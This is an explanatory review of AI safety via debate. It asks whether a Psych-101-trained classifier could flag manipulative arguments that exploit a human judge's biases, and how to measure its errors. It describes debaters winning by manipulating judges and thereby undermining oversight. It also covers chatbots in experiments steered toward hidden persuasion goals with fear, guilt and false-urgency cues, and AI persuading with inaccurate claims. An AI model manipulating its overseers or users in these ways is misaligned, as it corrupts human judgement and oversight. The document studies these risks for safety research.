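# Can a classifier trained on cognitive-bias data detect manipulative argument, and how should its errors be measured?

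## What is the classifier supposed to do in a debate?

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems in which two models argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, usually a person, decides which is right. The aim is to let people check answers they could not have worked out alone. However, a model might win by exploiting the judge's cognitive biases rather than by having the better case. One proposed remedy adds a third model, a classifier or "detector", which scores each statement for manipulation (influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning) and flags those that score too high. The detector would be trained on data from psychology experiments. It helps only if it can distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which works through evidence and reasons that the judge can examine. It can fail by flagging fair arguments or by missing manipulation.

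### Why supervise by debate at all?

Developers train AI models partly by having people rate or compare outputs, then pushing the model towards the kind of output they preferred. This becomes difficult when the model knows more about the task than its raters do. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of raters who cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether or how it will run. Raters also have prior beliefs, limited attention, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots, any of which can push their ratings in a consistent direction. The agenda treats this as a problem of designing a procedure that still rewards good outputs when the judges have these limitations. Researchers call the general task scalable oversight, and debate is one candidate procedure.

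*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules of debate. Two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human then picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information, and the other agent loses. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. The first agent answers Alaska and the second answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The first then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge needs no prior knowledge of passports, only the ability to weigh this last step. In theory, a strong debater would have raised a better objection if one existed, so this line of argument can stand in for all those the agents did not discuss, such as beaches or February temperatures.

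This depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They present this as an empirical claim, which could hold in one setting and fail in another. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) states the same condition in terms of persuading the judge: truthful arguments should have a systematic advantage. If true and false arguments are equally persuasive, the verdict gives no information about which answer is right. If false arguments are more persuasive, training on the verdicts teaches models to make false arguments.

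### Random error and systematic error

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show to argue that a system trained by debate is safe. They expect judges' random mistakes to average out over training, so judges do not have to be perfect. A judge who loses attention in one debate out of ten will sometimes reward the wrong side, but debaters can't plan for it. They worry about systematic error, for example from claims that play on human biases or emotions. If judges reliably trust a statistic that is stated confidently, debaters have a reason to supply one every time.

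A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from sound reasoning. In anchoring, for example, people's estimates stay too close to the first figure or account they hear, even when it is irrelevant. Irving and colleagues single out belief bias as a danger for debate. This is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) describe debate as amplifying whatever the judge brings to it. A judge who corrects a bias once somebody points it out will do better with debaters than without them, but one who welcomes statements that feed the bias may do worse, because two capable models are competing to supply them. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works only if the judge's ability is above some threshold, and they did not know whether people are above it.

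In recent experiments, debate seems to help human judges, though it leaves many of them wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested people on little-known scientific and technological topics, and arranged for about half of them to start from a false general belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where judges' accuracy was 70.1% after debate and 60.0% after a single adviser. The debaters in these experiments had no special training in exploiting bias.

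Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested that danger directly in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They generated 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits and rewrote one side's speeches in a style meant to trigger a particular bias, using anchoring, sheer length, jargon or logical fallacies. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Across 369 judges, the rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). No single style had a statistically significant effect. The team kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six language models towards the rewritten side and none away from it, so the figure describes rhetoric selected for its likely effect. It doesn't show how often a debater would use such rhetoric unprompted.

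The 88 judges who correctly named the manipulated side after the verdict had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Perhaps people discount manipulation once they notice it, in which case a detector that helps them notice it could also help them judge debates. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, so some judges may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

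They also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Part of that gap may come from the stories themselves, because there were only four and the speaking order never varied within a story. Still, a detector that scores statements one at a time would miss any effect of speaking order, because that effect does not come from any single statement.

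### The three-agent proposal

Buhl and colleagues briefly mention that debate protocols might let debaters block the types of claim that people are likely to get systematically wrong. In *Can We Trust the Judge?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Andreea Zaman turns a version of this idea into an experimental design in which a separate model decides what to block.

1. Two models debate a question. "Alice" is an ordinary model that argues without psychological tricks. "Eve" has had further training on Psych-101, a dataset of people's choices in psychology experiments, and is free to use persuasive techniques such as framing.
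2. A third model, "Bob", scores the debaters' subclaims, the individual statements that make up an argument, for the risk that they exploit a cognitive bias. Bob's training data is also Psych-101.
3. When a score passes a set threshold, Bob flags the subclaim. In one version of the experiment the judge never sees a flagged subclaim. In the other the judge sees it with a warning and has to evaluate it again.
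4. The judge rates the truth of each subclaim on a slider and reports a level of confidence, then picks the overall winner and reports confidence in that choice too.
5. The judge's ratings and Bob's flags both feed back into further training.

Zaman hopes that reducing bias would help judges settle on the right winner sooner, perhaps in two or three rounds instead of five. The essay reports no experiment, so these numbers are a guess. The name Bob can be confusing, because in the protocol that Buhl and colleagues have in mind, Bob is an "estimator" who assigns probabilities to the other side's subclaims rather than looking for bias.

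The scoring rule has three ingredients. For a subclaim x, each indicator f_i(x) records whether, or how strongly, x shows the marks of one known bias, such as a framing effect. Each weight w_i(x) sets how much that indicator counts. The weight can itself depend on the wording: Zaman suggests assigning more risk to a claim in absolutist language. Together they give the risk score b(x). In its simplest form this is a weighted sum,

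b(x) = w₁(x)·f₁(x) + w₂(x)·f₂(x) + …

and Bob flags x when b(x) exceeds the threshold τ, for which Zaman suggests something like 0.7. A cut-off of 0.7 means little unless the score has a fixed range. If the indicators run from 0 to 1 and the weights are non-negative and add up to no more than 1, the score also runs from 0 to 1.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) also puts a classifier into a debate, but it assumes that human answers are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions and that nobody knows which ones. One debater tries to prove a statement and the other tries to refute it. The second debater chooses a classifier that selects human answers to overrule, with a cap on how often it can do so. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the first can win only with an argument that holds up even if that fraction of human answers is wrong.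 Irving leaves errors to "other means" when people know where they occur. Zaman's Bob could be one of those means, because it relies on psychologists having already mapped where people go wrong. Bob has no cap, so only the threshold limits how much of the debate it flags.

### Two detectors under one name

The essay describes two detectors and calls both Bob. The first is a language model further trained on Psych-101 to predict what people will choose in an experiment. Something would still have to turn those predictions into a judgement about whether an argument is manipulative. The second is the formula, whose indicators and weights come from published findings about human bias. It needs no training on Psych-101, but it does need some way of recognising a framing effect in free prose, which is most of the problem. An effect measured in a laboratory might justify a large weight for framing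 without helping anyone identify framing in a passage.

The two could work together, for example with the trained model filling in the indicators. But either could fail without the other, so evidence that one works is not necessarily evidence that the other does. Zaman calls it a "core assumption" that training on bias data will let Bob detect manipulation in open debate, and describes the step from psychology tasks to natural argument as unproven. The essay names over-flagging and missed manipulation as the risks to measure.

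### Four outcomes and two error rates

An invented debate shows what measuring the classifier's errors involves. A town council asks whether to close an old bridge for the winter. Alice argues for closing it, which is the right answer, and Eve argues for keeping it open. Bob scores four of their subclaims and flags any that score above 0.7. Each flag counts as right or wrong according to a "reference label", which is stipulated in this example.

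| Subclaim | Reference label | Score | Flag? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve: "Every serious engineer already knows this bridge is sound." | Manipulative | 0.85 | Yes | True positive |
| Eve: "The bridge has been free of faults on 99.9% of days in forty years." | Manipulative | 0.40 | No | False negative |
| Alice: "If a support gives way at rush hour, people will die." | Fair | 0.75 | Yes | False positive |
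| Alice: "The March inspection found cracks in two of the six main supports." | Fair | 0.10 | No | True negative |

The first subclaim uses social pressure in place of evidence. Suppose the indicator for social pressure is at its maximum of 1, and the word "every" raises its weight from the usual 0.6 to 0.85. The score is then 0.85, and Bob flags the subclaim. The second subclaim is harder to classify. Suppose its figure is accurate. One day in a thousand over forty years is about fifteen days, and in this story all fifteen fell last winter. The subclaim is true, but its framing hides the timing, which is the one fact that matters. Bob lets it through because it reads as a sober statistic. He also flags Alice's remark about deaths, which frightens the reader but is a fair warning about cracked supports. In the version of the experiment that withholds flagged subclaims, the judge would never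 hear that warning.

"Positive" here means only that the detector raised a flag, whether or not the flagged statement is true. Eve's statistic would deserve both a high mark on the judge's truth slider and a flag. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) makes the general point that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how people interpret it. So the judge's mistakes about truth have to be counted separately from Bob's mistakes about manipulation. Zaman proposes separate measures, d′ and meta-d′, for the judge's mistakes.

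Two rates summarise Bob's mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of non-manipulative items that he flags. He flagged one of Alice's two, so it is 50%. The false negative rate is the share of manipulative items that he fails to flag. He missed one of Eve's two, so it is also 50%. The rates have different denominators, so if Alice made another hundred fair statements and Bob flagged none of them, the false positive rate would fall below 1% while the false negative rate would stay at 50%.

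Both rates depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, Bob stops flagging Alice's warning, so the false positive rate drops to zero, but he still misses Eve's statistic. At 0.3, he catches the statistic but flags the warning again. No threshold gets all four statements right, because Bob gave a fair statement (0.75) a higher score than a manipulative one (0.40). Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, and only a detector that ranks the statements better could reduce both.

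## What makes a flag right or wrong?

The bridge debate example included reference labels, but in a real debate someone has to assign them, and careful people can disagree about whether a passage manipulates its reader. Some of these disagreements are about the facts, and others are about what "manipulation" means. If the labellers change their definition, a correct flag can become a false alarm even though the text and the detector stay the same.

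### Manipulation and rational persuasion

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion relies on facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts), or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. An appeal to a shortcut is not always manipulative. For example, trusting an engineer's opinion of a bridge is a shortcut, but it probably leads to a better decision. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice", because people often do both at once. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client's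 body.

One philosophical idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers little besides subliminal advertising, if that worked as people imagine. It leaves out guilt trips, which give their targets something to think about. A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, but this is too broad. Graphic pictures of the harm from smoking may tell a smoker nothing new, yet they are not obviously manipulative. Alice's fair warning about deaths on the bridge also works partly through fear.

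Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The definition fits framing effects well. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die, and few would notice that the wording had influenced them. The definition fits nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips badly, because people usually notice them. Citing an expert is also a hard case, because a debater who says "trust the professor" hides nothing, even if the professor has no evidence.

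In Robert Noggle's 1996 account, a manipulator tries to put someone into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an emotion that does not suit the situation, or attention fixed on something unimportant. This account seems to handle the bridge debate best. Fear of a cracked bridge is appropriate, so Alice's warning is fair. Eve's 99.9% figure is true but draws attention away from last winter's faults, so it is manipulative. Peer pressure and nagging are again hard cases, because they can work on someone whose beliefs and feelings are not faulty. Philosophers also disagree about whether the mental state must actually be faulty or only seem faulty to the persuader.

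Noggle's account is hard for a detector to apply. Whether fear of the bridge is excessive depends on how bad the cracks are, which is what the debate is about, and whether trust in an expert is misplaced depends on the expert's evidence. Labellers who know the answer can settle these questions afterwards, but Bob has to score the sentence before they are settled.

Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition of manipulation will work. He thinks cases resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. If so, people will keep disagreeing about some labels, however careful the instructions are.

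### Why a manipulation detector is not a lie detector

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm comes from trying to get around a person's reasoning, and they hold that manipulation always causes it. Outcome harm occurs only if the persuasion succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for the person. Either kind can occur without the other. For example, good reasons might persuade someone to feed a child a nutritious meal that causes an allergic reaction nobody could have foreseen. Manipulating a friend out of returning to an abusive partner might leave the friend better off, despite the process harm.

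In debates, too, how someone argues is a separate question from whether the conclusion is true. In the table, closing the bridge is still the right answer, and the load test did happen.

| | Fair means | Manipulative means |
|---|---|---|
| **True conclusion: close the bridge** | "The March inspection found cracks in two of the six main supports." (No flag) | "Anyone who votes to keep it open will have blood on their hands." (Flag) |
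| **False conclusion: keep it open** | "In last week's test the bridge carried forty tonnes without moving." (No flag) | "Every serious engineer already knows this bridge is sound." (Flag) |

Bob should flag the right-hand column, whereas a detector of wrong answers would flag the bottom row. If the judge took Bob's flags as a verdict on the bridge, the judge would count Alice's remark about blood against closing it and get no warning about Eve's load test.

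A flag is evidence against a debater's answer only if debaters manipulate more often when defending the false side. They might, because the evidence for that side is weaker. But training rewards both debaters for winning, so the one defending the true side also has a reason to try a guilt trip.

### Four things a label could record

*BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) is a set of news articles labelled for cognitive bias triggers. In one of the invented examples used to train its annotators, Dr Helena Marsh, described as "a leading nutrition expert", warns that changes to a new formula could be devastating for children. Suppose Bob flags this passage. The table adds invented facts about the article, its readers and its writer, and shows whether the flag is right or wrong under each of four kinds of reference label.

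| What the label records | How to find out | Dr Marsh's warning | Bob's flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rhetorical device is present | Look for an appeal to authority | Yes | Correct |
| The passage meets the conditions for a bias trigger | Check whether the article gives any evidence besides her credentials | Yes, it gives none | Correct |
| Readers shift more than they would after a neutral version | Give each version to a random half of a group and compare their beliefs | No, both halves shift equally | False alarm |
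| The persuader meant to bypass reasoning | Find out what the writer knew and wanted | No, the writer believed the warning and ran out of space | False alarm |

If the article's next paragraph described a study by Dr Marsh that measured the harm, the second label would change to "no" and the first would stay the same. Similarly, all six language models that Fettach and De Bie tested marked a sentence as a trigger for authority bias because it cited a public health agency for a fact. That flag would be right if the label recorded any appeal to authority, but it was wrong by Fettach and De Bie's standard, under which the authority has to replace the evidence.

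The choice of label makes a large difference on real articles too. Other researchers had already labelled 32 of the articles for persuasion techniques, and six of the bias triggers closely match one of those techniques. For five of the six pairs, the two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa between 0.05 and 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Only 3 of the 12 articles with an authority bias trigger were also labelled for appeal to authority. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since even trained annotators agree only moderately about triggers.

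Rhetorical devices are probably the easiest of the four to label, but fair arguments often use them too. Trigger labels are closer to what Zaman wants Bob to score, but they still only predict how a typical reader would respond. Only an experiment can show whether readers actually change their judgments. This evidence matters most for debate, where the main concern is systematic error by the judge.

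Such an experiment depends heavily on the neutral version. A neutral version of Eve's statistic might be "the bridge has had about fifteen days of faults in forty years". Comparing the two would show the effect of the percentage, but would miss the more serious problem that both versions leave out that all fifteen days fell last winter. A larger shift is also not always worse, because a vivid warning might correct a reader who had underestimated the danger.

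Intent is the hardest of the four to apply to an AI debater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests many versions of a website and keeps whichever gets the response the site's owner wants. The resulting site could have features that would count as manipulative if a person had chosen them, although nobody did. A model that learns to debate by winning verdicts could pick up manipulative habits in the same way. Some philosophers loosen the intent requirement. Marcia Baron, for instance, thinks it is enough to aim to get one's way while being reckless about the means.

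### Do manipulative cues change minds?

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, counted manipulative cues and measured their apparent effects separately. They ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while a control group turned over cards with information favouring one side. Everyone then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it.

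The model always had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. Under "explicit steering", it was instructed to pursue that goal with particular manipulative cues. Under "non-explicit steering", its instructions did not mention cues, and it was told not to deceive or invent misinformation.

The decisions involved small amounts of money. In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then could ask to see an adviser and stake a bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they compared two food supplements, then could ask to consult an adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements.

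They counted eight cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning an out-group
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity
- false promises
- doubt about the participant's own perception
- doubt about the people and institutions around the participant, such as the news media

A second language model read every response in the policy experiments and marked the cues it found. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. So about 70% of responses from a model told to manipulate contained none of the eight cues, while some responses contained cues nobody had asked for. Labels based on the intent behind the instructions would therefore often disagree with labels based on cues.

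The accuracy of the cue counts depends on the model that produced them. On a set of clear examples labelled by outside experts, the model was right 94.8% of the time, with a precision of 92.8%, and it found 93.8% of the cues. The team also built a harder set using only responses that an earlier version of the model had flagged. On that set, the model agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time, and its precision fell to 69.9%. Because of how the responses were selected, the harder set provides little evidence about manipulation that the earlier version missed.

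When experts labelled a small sample of the hard cases, they agreed more with the model than with the lay raters. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a more stable idea of manipulation. But on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the experts' agreement was just 0.15 with the model and −0.046 with the lay raters. These figures suggest that neither the model nor either group of raters labelled the hard cases reliably.

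The next table shows how many of the initial opponents switched to the view that the model or the cards favoured. The percentages come from the published counts.

| Domain | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In public policy, both versions of the chatbot changed more minds than the cards. Explicit steering produced more than three times as many responses with cues as non-explicit steering, but it was not significantly better on any measure of belief or action. In health, explicit steering changed significantly more minds than non-explicit steering or the cards. In finance, it was better at strengthening opinions people already held (49%, against 42% for non-explicit steering and 17% for the cards). Cues might explain these differences, but the team counted cues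 only in the policy experiments.

Effects on action were smaller. About 40% of participants signed the petition after talking to either version of the chatbot, compared with 34% after the cards. Donations did not rise significantly. In finance, 62% staked their bonus after explicit steering and 60% after non-explicit steering, compared with 52% after the cards. In health, neither version significantly affected action.

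Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, participants in India were more likely to act, even though their existing opinions strengthened less. A label that records how far readers shift in one country may therefore be inaccurate in another.

The team also checked which cues appeared in the conversations where people changed their minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while maligning an out-group and casting doubt on the participant's environment were associated with more. These are correlations, and the team did not correct them for the number of tests. Perhaps the model appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, in which case the appeal need not have caused the failure to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of cues does not consistently predict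 success, and that evaluators should measure both frequency and success.

We can't tell from their experiments how much of the change was due to manipulation, because the control group read cards rather than chatting with a neutral version of the model. The chatbot's advantage could also have come from its facts or from the conversation itself.

### Persuasion by volume of facts

Facts may well have accounted for much of the persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. They randomly assigned each conversation one of eight persuasive strategies. When they told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, opinions moved by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Two strategies from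 research on persuasion did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which fits the argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across the experimental conditions. But some of those claims were false. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when its instructions stressed information, compared with 78% otherwise.

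Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 percentage points. They then coached the debaters and limited the AI to human message length and typing speed. The AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were inaccurate.

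A detector that looks for fear, guilt and social pressure would not flag most arguments that rely on factual claims. Often it would be right not to, since rational persuasion consists of giving people facts. But misrepresenting information counts as manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. Catching false claims takes a fact-checker, and knowledge of human biases is little help.

The volume of claims is harder to classify. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade better: each claim might add a little weight, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular listener, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If the last is right, a speech could exploit a bias even though every claim in it is accurate and fair, and a detector that scores one subclaim at a time would have nothing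 to flag.

The same experiments count against the extra weight that Zaman's formula gives to absolutist language. The AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders even though it used fewer intensifying words. The extra weight might therefore lead Bob to flag clumsy persuaders more often than effective ones.

All these conversations had a single persuader, whereas in a debate an opponent can reply. Answering 37 claims would take a long time, though, and a debater who leaves some unanswered may seem to concede them. Limiting speech length would address this more directly than a detector could, and Irving and colleagues already asked for short statements in their original rules.

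## What can a model learn from psychology experiments?

Bob's training data, Psych-101, records people's choices in psychology experiments. A model can learn a good deal from it about which options people will pick in laboratory tasks, but the dataset doesn't directly show whether a passage of argument is manipulative.

### What does Psych-101 contain?

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) assembled Psych-101 from 160 experiments with publicly available data, covering 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. They picked experiments they could put into words without losing much, and wrote the text versions by hand. Each record contains one participant's whole session: the instructions, what appeared on the screen, and each choice in order. The table paraphrases a shortened example from the paper.

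| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Choose between two lotteries by pressing N or U. A draw from the chosen lottery adds to your bonus. |
| Options | N pays 4 points with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing. U pays 3 points for certain. |
| Choice | The participant presses U. |

Lottery N is worth 3.2 points on average, so this participant gave up 0.2 points for certainty. Some people would call that a bias and others a reasonable dislike of risk. Nothing in the record classifies the choice as either. According to the *Psych-101* dataset card, each record has only three fields: the text, an identifier for the experiment and an identifier for the participant.

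The supplement to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* lists tasks in which participants learn which slot machine pays best, memorise digits, sort shapes into categories, or choose between money now and more money later. None of the listed tasks involves reading an argument and deciding whether to accept it. The closest is perhaps one in which participants compare two products using ratings from four experts. But these participants know how reliable each expert is, from 60% to 90%, and a manipulative appeal to authority usually omits that information.

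A model trained on Psych-101 estimates P(c | t, h), the probability of a choice c given a task t and the participant's earlier choices h. Bob needs P(m | x), the probability that a subclaim x is manipulative. Psych-101 has no labels for m, and it has hardly anything resembling x because the tasks don't involve a debater trying to persuade the participant. The lottery player, for example, preferred certainty without anyone arguing for it.

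Binz and colleagues describe the dataset as largely about learning and decision-making. They planned to add social psychology, the psychology of language and economic games. They also warn of a strong bias towards participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

Psych-101 contains 160 experiments, and all the choices in it come from humans. Researchers later train or test language models on these records. *Can We Trust the Judge?* incorrectly describes Psych-101 as over 130 classic tasks in multiple-choice format, given to both humans and language models. Many of the tasks do offer a fixed set of keys, but some, such as recalling digits, don't.

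The essay also states that training on Psych-101 improves a model's performance on tasks involving cognitive bias, theory of mind (working out what other people think) and moral reasoning. The dataset's list of tasks includes neither theory of mind nor moral reasoning, and Binz and colleagues used moral decisions only to test their model on unfamiliar material. And training on people's choices rewards a model for reproducing a bias, not for recognising one.

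### How did Llama become Centaur?

Binz and colleagues used Psych-101 to turn Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, into Centaur, a model that predicts human choices. They kept Llama's own parameters fixed and added low-rank adapters, small trainable components equal to 0.15% of its size. The model processed each transcript in full during training, but was trained to predict only the participant's choices. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor. Centaur's command of English and general knowledge therefore come from Llama, while the adapters trained on Psych-101 adjust its predictions towards human choices.

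The team scored predictions by negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln p over all choices, where p is the probability the model gave to the option the person picked. Lower scores are better. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of about 64%, and 0.58 to about 56%. The table compares Centaur with unmodified Llama and with models that psychologists designed for particular tasks.

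| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Changed cover story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Altered structure (three options to choose from) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

Scores cannot be compared across rows because the tasks differ in their number of possible answers. Centaur predicted best in every row. With new participants, it beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. In six further tests on unfamiliar tasks, including moral decisions and economic games, it scored better than Llama each time, although one difference was not significant. Versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned for purposes like following instructions or reasoning did not beat plain Llama, so the improvement seems to come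 from the human data rather than from fine-tuning itself.

The changes in the second and third rows are fairly small. Psych-101 already includes the spaceship version of the same task, as well as slot-machine tasks with two options and with more than three. The logical reasoning test comes closer to debate. Its questions are modelled on the American law school admission test, and the team deliberately kept logic problems out of the training data. Still, Centaur only had to predict how people would answer an exam, and no debater was trying to steer them.

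Centaur can also simulate a participant, with its own earlier choices fed back into the transcript. In a slot-machine task, simulated participants earned 54.1 points on average and real ones 52.8. In another task, the simulations reproduced both the average and the spread of strategies across people. This matters for any plan to use Centaur in place of a judge, though again the evidence comes from games with points.

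These comparisons put the specialised models at a disadvantage, because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur could pick up an individual's habits from the earlier choices in the transcript. In two experiments, one on gambles and one on money now or later, they also tested Centaur without the earlier choices. It did only about as well as the specialised models, reaching roughly half of the estimated ceiling on how predictable the choices are. There is usually no record of a debate judge's earlier choices, so this result is probably the more relevant one for Bob.

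### Does Centaur use the task or the earlier choices?

People's choices in a long experiment follow patterns. Someone may tend to repeat the last key or to alternate, and a model can exploit this without using the task. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. They found that Centaur beat specialised models even with no task in its input. In other tasks, it underperformed once they removed the choice history.

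Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the input in three ways, using the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each round and the choices.
- They removed everything except the choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever the rest of the text said.

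Liu and Ding reasoned that a model which followed instructions should do no better than chance when the instructions were removed or only the choices were left, and should always answer J when given the misleading instruction to do so. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks and Llama on two, both without instructions and with the misleading one. With only the choices, it beat the specialised models on two tasks. The other models' scores came from the original study, in which they had the full task. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

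Some of these results are less damaging than they look. In a gardening task, for instance, a transcript without instructions still describes each tree, the choice and the points, so a reader could work out much of the task. After the instruction to answer J, the transcript still shows the participant pressing other keys as well, so a good predictor of that person should ignore the instruction. The choices-only result is harder to dismiss. Centaur saw only a string of letters, with no description of the task, and still beat models designed for the task on two of the four tasks.

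However, Centaur did significantly better with its original input than in any of the altered conditions on all four tasks. Liu and Ding accept that it is sensitive to context, but suggest that the original wording may have helped because it resembled the training data. They ask for more unusual test cases but do not reject the general approach.

Much of Centaur's predictive accuracy probably comes from earlier choices, and some from the text. Bob would depend on the text's contribution, since he has to respond to the wording of a subclaim. Neither critique measures how Centaur's predictions change when an argument is reworded.

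Researchers also disagree about whether good prediction explains anything. Xie and Zhu worry that relying on choice sequences neglects how a task shapes behaviour. Binz and colleagues show how Centaur might help researchers find a theory of the mind, though they do not present it as a finished one. They used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain people's choices in the task with four expert ratings. The explanation it generated was that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The team then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule got wrong. In those cases, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. A revised rule that combined both considerations fitted the data as well as Centaur did, and people could still understand it.

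Debates don't resemble the training tasks, so a developer would want some evidence that whatever drives Bob's predictions about lotteries also applies to a judge reading a speech. If debates did resemble those tasks, a record of accurate predictions might be reason enough to trust Bob without an explanation.

### What do Psych-201 and newer models add?

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, the successor to Psych-101, in May 2026. The dataset contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants and is 3.5 times as large as Psych-101. The *Psych-201* project page had set a target of 100 million choices from nearly a million participants, so the dataset has about a quarter of the planned choices. It includes more studies of children and of different cultures than Psych-101, and its records can include details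 such as age, nationality and questionnaire answers.

Psych-201 also fills some of the gaps that matter for Bob, with studies of moral dilemmas, consumer choice and the detection of phishing emails. The phishing study is closest to Bob's job because it is about how well people can tell whether a text is deceptive. But a fake email is not much like a misleading argument, and this is one study among hundreds of experiments. The dataset still has no field that marks a text as manipulative.

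A base language model is trained only to continue text. Developers then train it to follow instructions or to reason its way to correct answers. When the team tested ordinary language models on Psych-201, they found that this further training made the models slightly worse at predicting human responses. Compared with base versions, the drop was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, measured as Cohen's d, a standardised difference. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. It was largest in tasks on reasoning and language. One possible explanation is that training for correct answers overwrites the heuristics and biases that human decisions depend on.

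Centaur was an exception. It predicted people better on Psych-201 tasks that were not in its training data, with an average d of 0.28. This result is probably the best reply to the criticism that Centaur only fits its training tasks. It doesn't settle the argument about choice history, because the Psych-201 transcripts also contain each participant's earlier choices.

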